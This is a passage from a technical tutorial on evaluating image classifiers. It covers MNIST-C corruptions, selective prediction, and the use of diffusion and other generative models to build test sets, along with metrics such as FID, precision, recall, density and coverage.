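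Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, directly measured how much such tuning inflates accuracy. They trained eight types of network on CIFAR-10, with 30 runs per type and 30 random combinations of settings per run. In each run they picked the best network twice, once by its score on separate validation images and once by its score on the test images. Picking on the test images raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points and left the order of the eight types unchanged. Networks picked either way did equally well, apart from noise, on the new CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues had collected. Thirty random trials are much less adaptive than a decade of researchers building on each other's results, and Fregonara and colleagues accept that a more adaptive search could inflate scores more. Even so, the effect would have to be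 many times larger to explain a drop of 3 points, let alone 15.

### Altered digits

Evaluators can also change the distribution on purpose. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) is a test of covariate shift that applies 15 alterations, or corruptions, to the MNIST test digits:

- Shot noise and impulse noise imitate faults in the imaging process.
- Glass blur, motion blur, fog and brightness imitate poor viewing conditions.
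- Shearing, scaling, rotation and translation change the digit's shape or position.
- A stripe of inverted pixels, spatter, a dotted line and a zigzag cover or cross parts of the image.
- Canny edges replace the digit with its outline.

Mu and Gilmer picked these alterations from 31 candidates, dropping those that affected networks in much the same way as another. They set the strength of each so that it lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks but left the digit readable to people. The scores are therefore useful for comparing classifiers, but they do not estimate how often a classifier would fail in any particular setting.

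The table gives accuracies for a standard convolutional network and for one with adversarial training, which means training on images with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors:

| Alteration | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% |
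| Canny edges | 67.2% | 79.8% |
| Translation | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| Average of all 15 | 90.7% | 78.8% |

(Mu and Gilmer give averages of 91.2% and 80.1%, which include the unaltered digits.) The standard network's error rate rises about twelvefold, and translation raises it the most. MNIST's makers centred every digit, so the network had no examples to teach it that position doesn't matter. The adversarially trained network does worse overall, probably because of how it resists small changes. Earlier research had found that such networks in effect round each MNIST pixel to black or white at a threshold of about 0.5. This removes small changes, but fog or added brightness can push the whole background past the threshold. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports that adversarial training severely reduced accuracy on MNIST-C, while training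 on noisy images improved it.

A second score, the relative corruption error, measures how much accuracy a classifier f loses to a corruption c compared with a baseline classifier b:

(E_f(c) − E_f(clean)) / (E_b(c) − E_b(clean))

where E is an error rate. The final score is the average over the corruptions, multiplied by 100, so the baseline scores 100. The adversarially trained network scores 449, but brightness alone contributes 189 of that. It costs this network 54 points of accuracy and the baseline only 1.9, and dividing by such a small number gives a ratio of 28. The accuracies for individual corruptions are more informative than either average.

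Training on the corruptions defeats the purpose of the test. When Mu and Gilmer trained the standard network further on all 31 candidate corruptions, its average accuracy on them reached 98.0%. When they left out one corruption at a time and tested on it, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Training on the others raised accuracy on translation from 56% to 87% but lowered it on stripes from 91% to 75%. Results reported under the name MNIST-C are not always comparable, because *RECAP* (2026) uses the name for a different set of 15 corruptions, including snow and frost, at five strengths each.

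### Checking that an altered image keeps its label

If an alteration makes a digit unreadable to people, the classifier's wrong answer still counts as an error, even though the test is at fault. Some alterations keep the label correct only up to a point, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Mu and Gilmer checked the labels by looking through the images themselves, and found that people could easily read most of the digits that their standard network got wrong.

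A stricter check, based on the ImageNet studies, would ask several people who have not seen the original labels to name the digit in each image. They could answer "can't tell", and some of the images would be unaltered digits that serve as controls. The alteration preserves labels if people give the original label about as often for altered digits as for the controls. The images that the classifier got wrong deserve the most attention, because any unreadable ones among them lower its score unfairly.

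Evaluators who use these answers to discard unreadable images need new answers to estimate how many remain, for the same reason that Engstrom and colleagues had to measure selection frequencies again. By the 3/n rule, if people agree with the original label on all 300 images in a random sample, the original label could still be invalid for up to 1% of the altered images. This would matter a great deal for a classifier with a 1% error rate, but little if the error rate were 10%.

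### Letting the classifier decline

In selective prediction, a classifier may abstain from labeling an image. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe such a system as a pair of functions, one that gives a label and one that determines whether to use it. Coverage is the share of images on which the system does not abstain, and selective risk is its error rate on those images.

The method accepts an answer if the softmax confidence is above a threshold. The confidence need not be an accurate probability, as long as correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The user sets a maximum error rate, and the method searches for the threshold that lets the classifier answer the most images while the exact binomial limit on the error rate stays below that maximum. Each step of the search adds another chance that the limit is wrong, so the method divides δ by the number of steps.

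Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 93.5%. They used about 5,000 images to set the thresholds and another 5,000 to check them. The last column of the table is the accuracy that a perfect choice of images to decline would give:

| Share answered | Accuracy on answered images | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 97.8% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
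| 96.0% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 93.2% | 96.2% | 100% |
| 89.7% | 97.4% | 100% |
| 84.7% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 78.6% | 99.1% | 100% |

The best possible figures follow from a formula in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025). An ideal classifier declines the images it would get wrong before any others. If its accuracy on all images is a and it answers a share c of them, its accuracy on the images it answers is a/c until it has declined every error, and 100% after that.

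Real systems fall short mainly because confidence is an imperfect guide to which answers are wrong. When the CIFAR-10 network declined 6.8% of the images, it avoided fewer than half of its errors, and most of the answers it withheld would have been correct. Rabanser and Papernot add that some images are ambiguous and that a change in the distribution can make the confidence threshold unsuitable. They also find that recalibration, which adjusts confidence values to match observed accuracy, barely helps. The usual methods raise or lower confidence without changing how the images rank, so the system still declines the same ones first. Combining several networks can change the ranking and works better.

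### Could a digit classifier reach six or seven nines?

The online post *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) compared the roughly 0.1% error rate of top MNIST classifiers with the much lower rate of fatal mistakes in human driving. Ivan Vendrov commented that existing networks could probably reach "6-7 nines" by answering "I don't know" for the confusing 0.2% of digits. Six nines means 99.9999% accuracy, or one error per million answers. When another commenter asked how, he suggested recalibrating the network and declining to classify any digit for which no class reached 90% confidence.

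Many good classifiers can't reach 99.9999% accuracy by declining 0.2% of digits, because that requires an accuracy of at least 99.8% before declining any. A classifier with 99.7% accuracy can reach at most 99.7/99.8, or 99.90%, even if every digit it declines is one it would have misclassified. The combined networks in Yadav and Bottou's comparison, which had an error rate of 0.32% on the recovered digits, could reach at most 99.88%.

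A classifier with 99.9% accuracy meets that requirement, but it would also need to decline nearly all the images it would otherwise get wrong. Out of every million digits, it gets 1,000 wrong and is allowed to decline 2,000. For six nines, the 2,000 must include at least 999 of the 1,000 errors, and for seven nines, practically all of them. The CIFAR-10 network avoided only about 80% of its errors when it declined more than twice as many images as it would otherwise have got wrong. Digits are easier to classify than photographs, but the gap between 80% and 99.9% is large.

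The 90% threshold is also too lenient. If the confidence values are accurate, one in 20 answers given with 95% confidence is wrong. If one accepted digit in 1,000 had 95% confidence, those digits would add 50 errors per million accepted digits.

The idea has some theoretical support. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener proved in 2010 that a selective classifier can avoid all errors while declining a share of images that shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Their proof assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the classifier is one of a finite set of candidates. MNIST does not clearly meet the first condition. The commenter gwern pointed out in the same discussion that it contains hopelessly ambiguous digits and wrong labels. If a neat 7 is labelled 1, any classifier that reads it correctly will be marked wrong, and nothing in the image would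 give it a reason to decline. The usual estimate of human error on MNIST is about 0.2%, but *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) notes that nobody had measured it on the whole test set.

The closest experiment is in *WisdomNet* (Tran and Aygun, 2026). *WisdomNet* trains a network to tell two classes apart and relabels the training images it gets wrong as "reject". It then adds a third output for that label and trains the network further on only those images. On pairs of MNIST digits, the resulting networks made no test errors, but they rejected from less than 0.5% to nearly 10% of the images, and far more than 0.2% for most pairs. Telling two digits apart is also easier than telling ten apart. Since MNIST has only about 2,000 test images for each pair, a network that makes no test errors could still have a true error rate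 of up to 0.15%.

The same limit applies to verifying the claim with existing digits. MNIST and the recovered digits provide 60,000 test images, so even a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about one in 20,000, or a little over four nines. Demonstrating six nines would take 3 million digits answered without an error, and seven would take 30 million. The labels would also have to be at least as reliable as the classifier. Even then, the result would apply only to digits from the same source, centred in the same way.

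## Drawing new realistic images from a learned distribution

Collecting millions of handwritten digits is expensive, but a trained generative model can produce as many as computing time allows. These images are useful for testing only if the model's learned distribution is close to the data distribution. The main kinds of model differ in how realistic and varied their images are, how fast they run, and whether they also return a probability density.

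### Why random pixels and averages fail

Choosing pixels at random almost never produces a realistic digit, because a random black-and-white grid has only about a 10⁻²⁰² chance of being a typical MNIST digit. Averaging real images doesn't work either. The average of a 3 and a 7 shows both shapes in mid-grey, with black only where the strokes overlap, and doesn't look like handwriting. Averaging two independent draws from the 784-dimensional Gaussian also gives an atypical result. It halves the variance of every pixel, so the average lies about √392, or 19.8, from the origin, well inside the shell of radius about 28 where the draws themselves fall.

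Most generative models instead start from a latent vector, which is easy to draw at random, and use a neural network to turn it into an image. Averaging two latent vectors can give a realistic image, even though averaging the pixels of two images does not. In *ROMS-IMLE*, Vashist and Li (2026) moved in a straight line between two latent vectors of a face generator, and the vectors in between gave plausible faces that changed smoothly.

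Training such a network would be simple if one could compute the density it gives to each training image and adjust the parameters to raise it. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain what stands in the way. A network can easily assign a number E(x) to each image x, and exp(−E(x)) is always positive, as a density must be. But a density must also add up to one, so the formula has to be

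p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images. Nobody can compute that integral for images of a useful size, and each family of models has its own way of avoiding it.

### Three ways to generate an image in one pass

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a Gaussian distribution q(z | x) over latent vectors, and the decoder turns a latent vector z back into an image. Training maximises

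E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where the average is over latent vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution and p(z) is a standard Gaussian. The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image accurately. The second keeps the encoder's distributions close to the standard Gaussian, so that a vector drawn from that Gaussian will decode to something sensible. The whole expression is never greater than log p(x), so it gives a lower bound on the log density. To generate a new image, one draws z from the standard Gaussian and runs the decoder.

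VAE images tend to be blurred, and Lai and colleagues trace this to the reconstruction term. With the usual Gaussian decoder, maximising that term means minimising the squared error between x and the decoder's output. The best output for a given z is then the average of all the training images that could have led to it. If an upright 1 and a slanted 1 have overlapping distributions in latent space, the decoder returns a mixture of the two for vectors in the overlap, a milder form of the earlier double exposure.

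Generative adversarial networks (GANs) avoid averaging by using a different loss. A generator G turns latent vectors into images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts D to maximise, and G to minimise,

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image. A blurred digit is easy to tell from a real one, so averaging does not help the generator. If p is the data distribution and q is the generator's, the best discriminator is D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which equals ½ everywhere once the two match. However, training is notoriously unstable, and the generator may end up producing only some kinds of image, such as convincing 1s and 7s but no 8s. This failure is known as mode collapse. GANs also return no density.

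A normalizing flow uses an invertible network f, so each image x = f(z) comes from exactly one latent vector, z = f⁻¹(x). Its density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f⁻¹(x)/∂x|

The determinant measures how much the inverse function stretches or shrinks a small volume around x. In one dimension, if x = 2z, the function spreads each unit of z over two units of x, so the density halves. The formula gives the exact density of any image, and training maximises that density over the training set. However, every layer must be invertible and have a determinant that is quick to compute. A flow for MNIST therefore needs 784 latent numbers, even if a dozen would describe most of the variation between digits. Lai and colleagues add that flows are hard to scale to large images.

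### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model generates an image, such as a digit, by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Each step is easier than generating the digit from noise all at once.

A noisy image is y = x + √t ε, where x is a clean image, ε is a standard Gaussian draw for each pixel, and t is the noise variance. (Many implementations also shrink the image as they add noise. Lai and colleagues write the noisy image as ax + √(1 − a²) ε, with a falling from 1 towards 0. Dividing by a gives the form used here, with t = (1 − a²)/a².) Training repeats three steps:

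1. Take a training image x and choose a noise variance t at random.
2. Add the noise to get y.
3. Give y and t to the network, which returns an estimate x̂(y, t) of the clean image, and adjust the parameters to reduce the squared error ‖x̂(y, t) − x‖².

Many models estimate the noise ε instead. This is equivalent, since subtracting √t ε from y leaves x. The advantage of estimating ε is that its scale is the same at every noise level.

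The denoiser that minimises squared error again returns an average, E[x | y], over all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each one is given y. This average is sharp when there is little noise, because these images are nearly identical, but it is a grey blur when there is so much noise that almost any image could have produced y.

This average determines the score function. The density of noisy images is

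p_t(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, t) dx

where N(y; x, t) is the Gaussian density with mean x and variance t. The gradient of N(y; x, t) with respect to y is N(y; x, t) multiplied by (x − y)/t. Taking the gradient inside the integral and dividing by p_t(y) therefore gives the average of (x − y)/t over the clean images that could have produced y:

∇ log p_t(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / t

This identity, often called Tweedie's formula, is the first of Guth and colleagues' two training equations with the sign reversed. A network that has learned to remove noise has therefore also learned which way to change an image to raise its density. The constant Z is not needed because the gradient of log Z is zero.

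To generate an image, one starts with pure noise at the highest variance and repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the estimate x̂(y, t) of the clean image.
2. Choose a variance s slightly below t.
3. Replace y with (s/t) y + (1 − s/t) x̂(y, t) + √(s(t − s)/t) z, where z is fresh Gaussian noise.
4. Set t to s, and stop when it reaches zero.

The first two terms of the formula move the image part of the way towards the current estimate, which is the same as adding (t − s) times the score. This reduces the variance of the old noise from t to s²/t, which is below s, so the formula then adds fresh noise to raise the total variance to s.

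A deterministic version adds no noise and moves only half as far, by (t − s)/2 times the score. With an exact score and very small steps, both versions give the same distribution of images. The deterministic path is reversible, so one can compute the density of an image along it, much as with a normalizing flow. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, note that this requires second derivatives, which take about twice as much computation as the score. They derived a formula that estimates the density during ordinary noisy sampling with no extra computation. The estimate is too high on average, but on small colour photographs its correlation with the density from the deterministic path was above 0.99.

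### A data distribution with two points

The whole process is easy to follow when each image is a single number. Suppose that the data are +1 and −1, each with probability ½. Given a noisy value y, the odds that it came from +1 rather than −1 are exp(2y/t), so the best denoiser is

E[x | y] = tanh(y/t)

and the score is (tanh(y/t) − y)/t. The table follows the value y = 0.5 through several noise levels. The last column is the chance that a value of 0.5 at that noise level came from +1, which is also the chance that an exact noisy sampler passing through that value will end at +1.

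| Noise variance t | Best denoiser | Score | Chance of ending at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.46 | −0.04 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 1.86 | 98% |
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 12.5 | over 99.99% |

At t = 1 the score is slightly negative, so it moves y slightly towards 0, even though +1 is the more likely outcome. At t = 0.25 the same value gets a strong push towards +1. The reason is that the density of noisy values has a single peak at 0 when t is 1 or more, but two peaks with a dip between them when t is smaller. Fresh noise can still carry a value of 0.5 at t = 1 over to the other side, and this happens in 27% of runs. By t = 0.25 it happens in only 2%, so most of the choice between the two data points takes place over a fairly narrow range of noise levels. (With the deterministic sampler, the sign of the starting noise decides the outcome, because a path never crosses 0.)

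More generally, for two equally likely images a distance D apart in pixel space, the single peak splits in two when the noise variance falls below D²/4. Two digits that differ by full contrast in 100 pixels are 10 apart, so the peak splits at a variance of 25. For two copies of a digit that differ by a tenth of full contrast in one edge pixel, it splits only at 0.0025. A real dataset contains more than two images, so these values are only a rough guide, but they explain why a diffusion model settles the overall shape of a digit first and its edges last.

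The example also shows why the sampler needs many steps. A single step from t = 1 to 0 replaces y with the denoiser's output, 0.46. This is the probability-weighted average of the two data points, and it does not occur in the data. With small steps, the sampler moves only slightly towards each average before computing a new one, and the averages become sharper as the noise falls.

### Choosing the class and strengthening it

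An evaluator testing a digit classifier usually wants images with known labels. The simplest way to get them is to give the network the label c as an extra input during training. The network then learns E[x | y, c], the average over clean images of that class only, and the same sampler draws from p(x | c). To match MNIST's mix of digits, the evaluator draws each label with its frequency in MNIST and then draws an image for that label.

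Most published image models go further and use guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the label. In the common "classifier-free" form, the network also learns to work without a label, and the sampler replaces the score with

s ∇ log p_t(y | c) − (s − 1) ∇ log p_t(y)

where s is the guidance strength. Setting s = 1 gives ordinary sampling from the class. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores is the gradient of log p_t(c | y), so a higher s pushes the image towards regions where the label is more obvious. It also doubles the cost, because each step runs the network twice.

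Guidance greatly improves the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, for which lower is better. Vashist and Li list results for 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images in which guidance with a strength of 1.5 lowers the FID of a diffusion model called DiT-XL/2 from 9.60 to 2.27, and that of SiT-XL/2, a closely related model, from 8.30 to 2.06. However, Liang, Huang and Ling (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action*, found that as they raised the strength, the FID fell and then rose again, while the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier gives the images confident and varied labels, kept rising.

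Stronger guidance produces fewer ambiguous images. If we ignore the noise levels, guidance draws from a distribution proportional to p(x | c) p(c | x)ˢ⁻¹, though real guided samplers follow this only approximately. Suppose that 80% of handwritten 7s are unmistakable and the other 20% look equally like 1s, so that p(c | x) is 1 for the clear digits and ½ for the ambiguous ones. Ambiguous digits then make up 20% of the generated 7s at s = 1, 11% at s = 2, and only 3% at s = 4. A classifier is most likely to fail on these digits, so its accuracy on strongly guided images will probably be too high.

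### How the families compare

The table summarises the main differences. It also includes autoregressive models, which generate an image one pixel at a time, conditioning each pixel on the ones before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these conditional probabilities.

| Family | Network passes per image | Density | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 1 | Lower bound | Blurred images |
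| GAN | 1 | None | Unstable training, missing kinds of image |
| Normalizing flow | 1 | Exact | Restricted choice of network |
| Autoregressive model | One per pixel | Exact | Slow sampling |
| Diffusion model | Tens to hundreds | Lower bound, or computed along the deterministic path | Slow sampling |

To compare realism and coverage, Vashist and Li report precision and recall as well as FID. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. Their results for ImageNet include these:

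| Model | Type | Steps | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 1 | 7.03 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 1 | 2.45 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion, guided | 250 | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Diffusion relative, guided | 250 | 2.06 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| iMeanFlow | One-step | 1 | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| ROMS-IMLE | One-step | 1 | 2.56 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

BigGAN has the highest precision and by far the lowest recall. Its images look real, but they cover only a small part of what ImageNet contains. A test set made with it would therefore miss many photographs a classifier has to handle. The diffusion models cover about twice as much at nearly the same precision.

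Plain variational autoencoders (VAEs) no longer compete in such comparisons, but many recent generators work on compressed images and use a VAE's decoder to produce the pixels. The encoder that Liang and colleagues use turns a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, into 4,096 numbers. This greatly reduces the generator's computation, although the decoder limits the accuracy of fine detail.

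### One-step generators of 2025 and 2026

Hundreds of steps per image take a lot of computation when the aim is to generate millions of test images. Researchers have reduced the number of steps mainly by distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the results of a slow diffusion model, and by training fast generators from scratch. *MeanFlow* (2025), which takes the second approach, learns the average direction of a stretch of the deterministic path, so that a single step can cover the whole stretch. Liang and colleagues list its FID on ImageNet as 3.43, and that of its successor iMeanFlow as 1.72. *MeanFlow*'s generator works on compressed images, which a separate decoder must turn into full images. *CrossFlow* (2026) reached an FID of 1.62 in one step without a separate decoder.

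Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, dispensed with the path altogether. In each training step, the generator produces a batch of images, and the method computes a small displacement for each one:

V(x) = (weighted average of real images − x) − (weighted average of generated images − x)

Both averages weight each image y in proportion to exp(−‖x − y‖/τ), where τ is a constant, so images near x count more. The first bracket pulls x towards real images and the second pushes it away from other generated ones. Training then moves the generator's output from x to x + V(x). If the generated and real images have the same distribution, the pull and the push cancel and the images stop moving. The push also counters mode collapse by spreading out images that have bunched together. Pixel distances are a poor measure of how similar two images' content is, so Deng and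 colleagues compute the displacements from the features of a separately trained network. Their generator reached an FID of 1.54. Zero displacement does not guarantee matching distributions in general, but they give conditions under which the distributions approximately match.

Liang and colleagues refined this approach. A generator's outputs all depend on the same parameters, so an update that moves one image also moves the others, and some combinations of displacements are much harder to produce than others. Their method looks for displacements that keep most of the progress towards the data with only small changes to the parameters. It reached an FID of 1.05 in one pass, compared with 1.13 for the best multi-step model in their table, which takes 50 guided steps.

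Vashist and Li's simpler method generates a large batch of images, matches each training image to the nearest one in the batch, and moves that generated image closer to the training image. Because every training image gets a match, the generator cannot leave out a rare kind of image the way a GAN's generator can. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, the method had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.62 and 0.57 for a diffusion sampler with 100 steps. On ImageNet, however, its recall of 0.50 was lower than that of the diffusion models.

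A low FID or a high precision can hide a loss of variety, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Align the Pair, Not the Sample*. They took a partly trained one-step generator and added a loss that pulled the features of each generated image towards a target, such as the features of a random real image of the same class. Recall fell from 0.45 to between 0.15 and 0.25 in all 17 versions of the loss they tried, while precision stayed the same or rose in 16. If the target carries no information about the particular image, the generator can best reduce the loss by moving every image towards the average of its class. The generated dogs became close-up, centred dogs on plain backgrounds. After Li and colleagues switched the loss off and continued training, recall was still only 0.24.

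The same kind of loss also helped when applied to noisy versions of real images, with the clean version of each image as the target. Recall then rose slightly, and the final model reached an FID of 1.155 without guidance.

One-step images can still differ from real photographs despite these scores. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) compares distributions using fourteen image networks instead of the single one behind FID, on a scale where real photographs score 1. The best earlier generator scored about 2.05, and the paper's own one-step model scored 1.30. That model was trained to match real images in the features of ten such networks, which may give it some advantage on this kind of measure. One-step generators also generally return no density, so they can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs by density.

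### Steering towards high density

Karczewski and colleagues tested what happens when looking for the images with the highest density, which might seem sensible if low-density images are often failures. Their method runs an ordinary diffusion sampler down to a chosen noise level, then continues without adding fresh noise. These later steps leave out the third term in the update formula above but still move the full distance towards the estimate.

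For example, suppose that the data come from the 784-dimensional Gaussian and the sampler stops adding noise at variance t. With very small steps, the final image lies about 28/√(1 + t) from the origin. This distance is 14 for t = 3 and 2.8 for t = 99, where the image is close to plain grey. The deterministic sampler also adds no noise, but it ends at the right distance, about 28, because it moves only half as far at each step.

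On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared the resulting images with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher density. They then applied the method to models of faces, churches and ImageNet photographs. Stopping the noise early, at a high level, produced blank images. Moderate levels produced images that looked like cartoon drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and low levels produced blurred photographs. Drawings with flat colours and clean outlines have a higher density than photographs because they have less detail.

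Two further experiments with faces support this explanation. Blurring real test photographs always raised their density, and stronger blur raised it more. Karczewski and colleagues also measured the amount of information in each image by the size of its compressed file, and found that images with smaller files had higher log density, with a 97% correlation. They calculated this on 192 photographs at each of seven strengths of blur, so part of the correlation reflects the wide range of blur rather than differences between ordinary faces. But the unaltered photographs that Guth and colleagues measured show the same tendency.

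Ordinary sampling almost never produces the highest-density images, because the regions around them hold almost no probability mass. Evaluators should therefore sample from the learned distribution rather than maximise its density. They should keep the fresh noise that a noisy sampler adds, and should not rank generated images by density and keep the top ones. A test set chosen by density would consist of the plainest images the model can produce.

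### Steering towards rare images

Ordinary sampling reproduces the frequencies in the data, so it rarely produces images with unusual poses or settings. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, steered a diffusion model towards such images. They first considered using the model's density to decide which images count as rare, but it agreed poorly with other measures and with human judgement. One likely reason is that the density a model assigns to an image's pixels depends heavily on the amount of fine texture, however common the subject is.

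Instead, they measured rarity with the features of a classifier. For each class c, they fitted a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to the features of the training images. The hardness score of an image with features f is its negative log density under that Gaussian:

H = ½ [(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) + log det Σ + k log 2π]

where k is the number of features. A dog in a typical pose has features near the mean and a low score, whereas a dog seen from an odd angle has a higher one.

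Each step of Sehwag and colleagues' sampler adds two terms to the usual update. The first moves the image towards a higher hardness score for its intended class. Used alone with a large weight, this term ruins the images, since a badly distorted dog also has unusual features. The second term uses another classifier, trained to tell real images from generated ones, to make the image look more real. They gave the two terms equal weight as a compromise between rarity and realism.

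On ImageNet, the resulting images had higher hardness scores than ordinary samples or real photographs. Compared with ordinary samples, they were also farther from their nearest real neighbours and lay in sparser neighbourhoods. Their average distance from the nearest training image was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real validation photographs, which is some evidence that they were not copies of training images.

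The alternative is to draw ordinary samples and discard all but the rare ones, which becomes slow as the target hardness rises. Producing 5,000 images in the highest range of hardness tested would take 16.8 days this way on one graphics processor, while the steered sampler took 2.8 days. For images of moderate hardness, the two methods took about the same time.

The method measures rarity using a classifier's features, and Sehwag and colleagues note that the sampler can exploit this, for example by removing the background to produce a large change in the features. An evaluator should therefore measure rarity with a different network from the one under test, and check that people still recognise the intended object. The error rate on steered images is also a poor estimate of the error rate on ordinary ones, because steering deliberately changes how often each kind of image appears. Estimating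 the ordinary rate requires unsteered samples, drawn with little or no guidance.

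## Checking that generated images are realistic, varied and new

Evaluators should check generated images for realism, variety and novelty before using them as test data. If some generated digits are malformed, a classifier's errors on them unfairly lower its measured accuracy. If the generator leaves out kinds of digit that are hard to classify, the classifier isn't tested on them and its measured accuracy is too high. If the images are copies of training digits, a classifier trained on the same digits will probably get them right, even if it would misclassify new ones.

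### The Fréchet inception distance

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) combines realism and variety in one number. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. They ran the real training images and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and took the 2,048 outputs of its last pooling layer as each image's features. The score compares the mean and covariance of the two sets of features:

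FID = ‖m − mᵣ‖² + Tr(C + Cᵣ − 2√(C Cᵣ))

Here m and C are the mean vector and covariance matrix for the generated images, and mᵣ and Cᵣ are those for the real ones. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and √ is the matrix square root. The first term is large if the average features differ. The second is large if the features vary by different amounts or in different combinations. With only one feature, the formula becomes

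(m − mᵣ)² + (σ − σᵣ)²

where σ and σᵣ are the standard deviations.

In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) use three imaginary generators to explain what an evaluator can't learn from a single score. Generator A matches the data. Generator B covers all of the data but also produces many images unlike anything in it. Generator C produces only realistic images but leaves out much of the data. Suppose the one feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images, and all three generators get the mean right. If their standard deviations are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, then A scores 0, while B and C both score 0.25. An evaluator could tell from these scores that B and C are worse than A, but not that B lacks realism and C lacks variety.

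A score of 0 does not guarantee a match either, because very different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. For example, a standard Gaussian has the same mean and covariance as a uniform distribution between −√3 and √3 in every coordinate.

Copying the training set gives an excellent score. Heusel and colleagues computed the real mean and covariance from the training images, so a generator that returned the whole training set would score exactly 0. Copies of a small part of it do nearly as well. Vashist and colleagues scored random subsets of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images as if a generator had produced them. A subset of 10,000 scored 4.13, and one of 50,000 scored 0.85. Even 10,000 photographs repeated five times each scored 3.47, much better than the 6.67 of BigGAN, one of the GANs in the earlier comparison. (These figures also show how strongly FID depends on the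 number of images, so only scores based on the same number are comparable.)

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, used nearest neighbours to measure realism and variety separately. They draw a ball around the features of each real image, just large enough to reach its kth nearest neighbour among the real images, with k often set to 3. Together, these balls approximate the region that real images occupy, and a second set does the same for generated images. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed density and coverage, which use only the balls around real images.

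| Measure | Aspect | Balls around | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Realism | Real images | Share of generated images inside at least one ball |
| Recall | Variety | Generated images | Share of real images inside at least one ball |
| Density | Realism | Real images | Average number of balls that contain a generated image, divided by k |
| Coverage | Variety | Real images | Share of balls that contain at least one generated image |

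If the two distributions match, density averages 1, though it can go higher, and coverage averages about 1 − 1/2ᵏ for large sets of equal size. This is because a real image is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours in the combined collection are all real, and each neighbour has an even chance of being real. With k = 5, the expected coverage is about 97%.

Precision and recall have no such formula, and can be far from 1 even for a perfect generator. When Naeem and colleagues drew both sets from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97.

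Outliers also distort precision and recall, because an isolated image has a very large ball. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the extreme case of a generator that returns only the two training images farthest apart. Its precision is 1, since both images are real. With k = 1, each of the two balls has a radius equal to the largest distance in the training set, so each contains every training image. Nearly all new real images will also fall inside them, so recall is about 1.

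A milder version of this problem occurs when a generator produces too few images of some classes. Naeem and colleagues used real MNIST digits to imitate a generator that produces a growing share of 0s. Coverage fell steadily, but recall did not fall until more than 90% of the digits were 0s, presumably because the few other digits lay far apart and so had large balls. In a similar test on ImageNet, Vashist and colleagues took 90% of the images from 100 of the 1,000 classes, and recall rose from 0.71 to 0.74.

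Density and coverage also have faults. In *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, Park and Kim (2023) found that density was biased and varied a lot between runs with 10,000 samples or fewer. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density also becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows very large. Coverage counts a ball as covered once a single generated image falls inside it, which can hide large differences in variety. When Park and Kim widened the spread of a generated distribution from 0.2 to 1, coverage stayed at 1.

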